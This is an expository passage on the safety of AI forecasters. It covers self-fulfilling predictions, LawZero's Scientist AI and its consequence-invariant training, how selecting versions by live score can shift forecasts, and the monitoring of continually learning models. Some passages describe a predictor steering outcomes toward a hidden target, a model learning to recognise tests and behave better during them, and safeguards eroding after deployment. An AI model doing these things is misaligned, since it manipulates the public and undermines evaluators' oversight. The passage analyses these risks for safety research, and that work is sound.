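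Training on newer text also carries a risk, because AI systems wrote more of it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model asked for an impressive piece of work will predict what a powerful and possibly malicious AI would write. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from humans in 1990 and from a computer in 2022. Training only on older data would reduce the risk, but they accept that it could make the model much less competitive. Filtering out AI-written text would let developers use newer data, but any that slipped through would teach the model to predict such text.

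Self-fulfilling forecasts are a separate problem. Historical data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast changed an outcome, or should have but didn't, so training on them leaves open how the model will treat its own influence once people use it. It might ignore that influence, or it might look for a forecast that makes itself come true, such as a predicted fall in a share price that starts a sell-off. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model that does the latter would favour predictable worlds, which are not generally good ones.

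They mention one exception in a footnote, where a close predecessor of the model has influenced the data. Periodic retraining makes this the normal case. The training data for the second version of a public forecaster can include the first version's forecasts and the outcomes that followed. That record doesn't reward the second version for influencing outcomes, but it would help a model already inclined to choose self-fulfilling forecasts to find them.

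The remedies that Hubinger and colleagues discuss are poorly suited to making current forecasts. One is to ask only about times before the model existed, which rules out forecasting next month. Another is to condition on people ignoring the model's output because of a random draw, much like an erasure. They are pessimistic about this because other AI systems might still predict the output and act on it. They prefer to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems. That may suit their main purpose, which is to obtain the research that people would produce in such a world, but it is a poor basis for forecasting actual share prices.

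### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a design for a predictor with no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The argument depends on requirements that a future system would have to meet, and the researchers have not yet specified complete algorithms for meeting them.

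The Predictor, the core of LawZero's Scientist AI design, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and a fixed dataset.

Before training, a separate process sorts the data into facts and "communication acts". Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular source on a particular date, and the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. This could weaken the feedback loop in which a forecaster reads its own 70% forecast in a newspaper and raises it to 84%. The article would be recorded as a report of somebody's forecast,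 and the Predictor could discount it if the record also showed where the figure came from.

The central safety requirement is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of deploying its outputs. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. The requirement covers the training objective, the weight updates and the choice between checkpoints (versions saved during training). A developer may compare checkpoints by how well they fit the fixed dataset, but not by their errors after deployment.

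Under the formal definition, swapping future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand doesn't change how training proceeds. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast of a rise sets the actual chance of a rise, between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a hidden target of +10 could reach it by forecasting that rises are more likely below 10 and falls are more likely above it. Swapping up and down turns this into a predictor with a target of −10, and training must treat the two alike. A predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't steer the number toward +10 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer toward zero, because the swap doesn't change that target.

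The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. Ordinary software around it, called the Scaffold, looks for a forecast q that remains correct once people have seen it:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Q is the Predictor's output, and "do" marks publication as an action that changes the world. For the bill whose chance of passing is 0.1 + 0.8p, the Scaffold would publish the stable forecast, 50%, rather than 0% or 100%, which would score best. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all meet the condition, so the Scaffold must choose by an explicit criterion that people can audit. If the criterion were lowest predicted harm, for example, it would publish 10%. The Scaffold also withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with publishing nothing.

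The dataset stays fixed during a training run. A user can still put this morning's facts into the context x, so the design is compatible with retrieval. If the developer observes what happened after the Predictor's forecasts, they may add those observations only as ordinary records in an enlarged dataset for a later run.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that the same causal mechanisms govern the past and the future. If the pass rate of bills falls, the cause must be a change in circumstances, such as a new majority leader, rather than a change in those mechanisms. This assumption is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't help a Predictor whose data omit the changed circumstance. Like any other frozen model, that Predictor would need new records and perhaps a new run.

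| Design | How current facts get in | How fresh outcomes get in | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | With the question | As scores for hidden answers | Few labels, and some questions go unanswered |
| Conditioned predictive model | As observations in the prompt | In dated text used to train a new model | Newer text contains more AI writing |
| Scientist AI | As context for the query | As records in the next run's dataset | A training run for each refresh |

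### From one run to many

The main theorem in the Scientist AI paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit despite the safeguards. It states that

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 risky messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

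Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent, since misunderstanding one kind of message could cause thousands of them. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it applies to one Predictor at a time.

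If a developer retrains k times, each time from fresh random weights, and each run has at most a CR chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, then the chance that at least one run produces one is at most kCR. If CR is 10⁻¹¹, a hundred runs raise the bound to only 10⁻⁹.

Starting each run from the previous version's weights would save computing, but it weakens the argument because the second run would no longer begin from an unstructured population in which dangerous Predictors are rare. If each run can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors by C, the bound after k runs is roughly CᵏR. With C = 10 and R = 10⁻¹², the bound reaches 1 after twelve runs and no longer guarantees anything. This calculation ignores changes in the loss and in the definition of danger as the dataset grows, but it shows why a safety case for a series of versions has to specify how each one starts.

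Selecting versions by live score causes a different problem, although the bound holds up fairly well for elaborate harms. Even if live testing always picked out a dangerous Predictor when there was one, choosing among 1,000 independently trained candidates would raise the bound from 10⁻¹¹ to at most 10⁻⁸. But slightly too bold forecasts require no coordinated deception, and ordinary training errors will produce many of them.

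The bill example shows how such errors can build up. Take a simple forecaster that refits to recorded outcomes, without Scientist AI's check for self-consistency. Each new run fits the outcomes that followed the last chosen version, but its forecast misses by two percentage points. The developer trains two candidates, one two points too high and one two points too low, publishes forecasts from each for separate sets of bills, and keeps the better scorer. If the current forecast is d points above 50%, refitting shrinks the gap to 0.8d, and the bolder candidate adds two points:

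d → 0.8d + 2.

The published forecast starts at 50%, rises to 52%, 53.6% and 54.9%, and eventually settles at 60%. Every run stays within two points of the data and none rewards influence, but choosing between runs turns a two-point error into a ten-point shift.

The effect would be hard to produce by accident in a legislature, because near the end of this process the developer would need about 3,600 bills per candidate for the difference in scores to reach twice its standard error. An advertising company could collect that many cases almost immediately.

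A developer of Scientist AI who chose versions by their results in deployment would break the design's rules, because Bengio and colleagues' description of consequence-invariant training excludes any loop in which deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer apply to what the developer was doing. Less obvious choices, such as reusing the training settings of whichever version did best in public, could have a similar effect. Rules for developers also can't stop customers from moving to the supplier with the best public record. If other suppliers then copy it, the market works much like the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

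### Live tests that don't reward influence

Developers have good reason to want live scores, because questions about the future are the most trustworthy test of a forecaster. No training data or search result can contain the answers. Bengio and colleagues permit fixed test suites, but a suite of past questions becomes less useful once its answers appear in newer training data.

Testing candidate versions on live questions is compatible with consequence-invariance if their forecasts can't affect the outcomes. A new version can forecast in secret while the current one continues to publish. It can also forecast facts that are already settled but not yet public, such as last month's inflation rate. A counterfactual oracle's hidden answers are a third source of such forecasts. With 10 hidden answers a day, a developer could compare two versions on 400 questions in 40 days, plus the time the questions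 take to resolve. Strictly, Bengio and colleagues allow selection only on measures derived from the fixed dataset, so a developer of Scientist AI would first have to record the outcomes in that dataset.

Tests that keep forecasts secret can't show how accurate a forecast will be after people react to it. A developer who needs to know that has to publish forecasts, but can limit how much the results affect the choice of version. Picking the best of 1,024 candidates by live score is equivalent to making ten yes-or-no choices based on live outcomes (log₂ 1,024 = 10), while rejecting only the worst 5% is equivalent to making less than a tenth of one (log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07). Rejecting only the worst can still catch a broken model, and it leaves much less opportunity for influence over outcomes to accumulate.

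### Three expectations about demand

Demand for current answers may gradually push companies away from these designs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the pressure towards continual learning "immense", because users want models that adapt to them and businesses want models that improve from feedback. A company that trained on all 1,000 daily outcomes would have a hundred times as many labels as a counterfactual oracle that hid 1% of its answers. Cursor's models show that companies will train on live reactions for reasons other than drift. But most of this evidence comes from advertising and coding, where feedback is fast. A company that forecasts events six months away gains much less from daily training, so its more cautious rivals lose less by forgoing it.

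Others may expect retrieval and occasional retraining on fixed data to remove most of the pressure. The Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that knows nothing about a software library released in March. A frozen assistant could read the library's documentation. The success of forecasting bots with search supports this view, but it is little evidence of how a model left unchanged for five years would perform.

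A third view is that how developers choose each successor matters more than how often they update. It follows from the difference between refitting and selection, and experiments by Krueger and colleagues support it, though they used toy environments. Selection may do little harm in practice if most real forecasts have little influence, or if live scores are too noisy to reveal that influence.

The last two views are compatible, because retrieval that keeps a model useful for longer also reduces how often anyone has to choose a successor.

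### Safety tests that expire

Safety test results also become outdated when a predictor keeps learning in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrated this in January 2026 with CodeBot, an imaginary assistant that passes its tests and then continues to learn from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. CodeBot gradually learns to comply when users object, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the report on its refusals no longer describes how it behaves.

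Continual learning creates a similar difficulty for law. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 base some of their rules on the computing power used in training. That measure is less informative if a model can gain dangerous abilities after training. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In one of the paper's examples, a developer builds a model that does not discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but may be the least able of the three to detect it. Wilf-Townsend accepts that continual learning in general-purpose models may never arrive, or may turn out to be harmless.

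For online training, the Initiative lists four possible remedies, none of them fully developed:

- drift bounds, which require a new evaluation once a model has moved too far from the version that evaluators tested
- logs of what the model learned after deployment
- a separation between parts of the model that hold safety behaviour and parts that keep learning
- continuous certification, with regulators able to watch the model's behaviour as it changes

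Drift bounds need care with a forecaster because its answers should change with the news. A developer could use a fixed set of old questions, each with the evidence available at the time, and measure how far the forecasts move between releases. The developer must also compare each release with the version that evaluators tested. In the bolder-candidates example, no release moved the forecast by more than two points from the previous one, so a three-point limit between neighbouring releases would never have triggered. The same limit measured from the original 50% would have triggered at the second release.

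A log for a forecaster should record more than the training examples. For each outcome, it could note whether anyone had seen the forecast and whether the developer used the outcome to train a model, test it or choose between versions. If the log leaves out which outcomes were used to choose between versions, an auditor could find nothing wrong in any single run and still miss selection across runs.

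Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing a general-purpose system after every update is impractical, especially if it learns separately from each user. They propose simulating long periods of use before release and pausing the learning at points to test the system. They would use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change, and a circuit-breaker would pause or reverse the system's learning if the monitor predicted a bad outcome. They warn that small differences in experience may grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting, and that a simulation may never reach some of the behaviours a system could settle into. For a public forecaster, the simulation would also need realistic readers who react to its forecasts, and developers find those reactions the hardest thing to measure.

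A model that is constantly tested and learns from everything it encounters may also learn to recognise tests and behave better during them. Evaluators would have to keep their questions out of the data used to update the model.

An evaluation can become outdated even if the model's weights are frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that long conversations can already weaken a model's safeguards, and a system that stores notes or documents can change from one session to the next. But these changes are easier to undo than changes to the weights. The Initiative notes that a developer can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.
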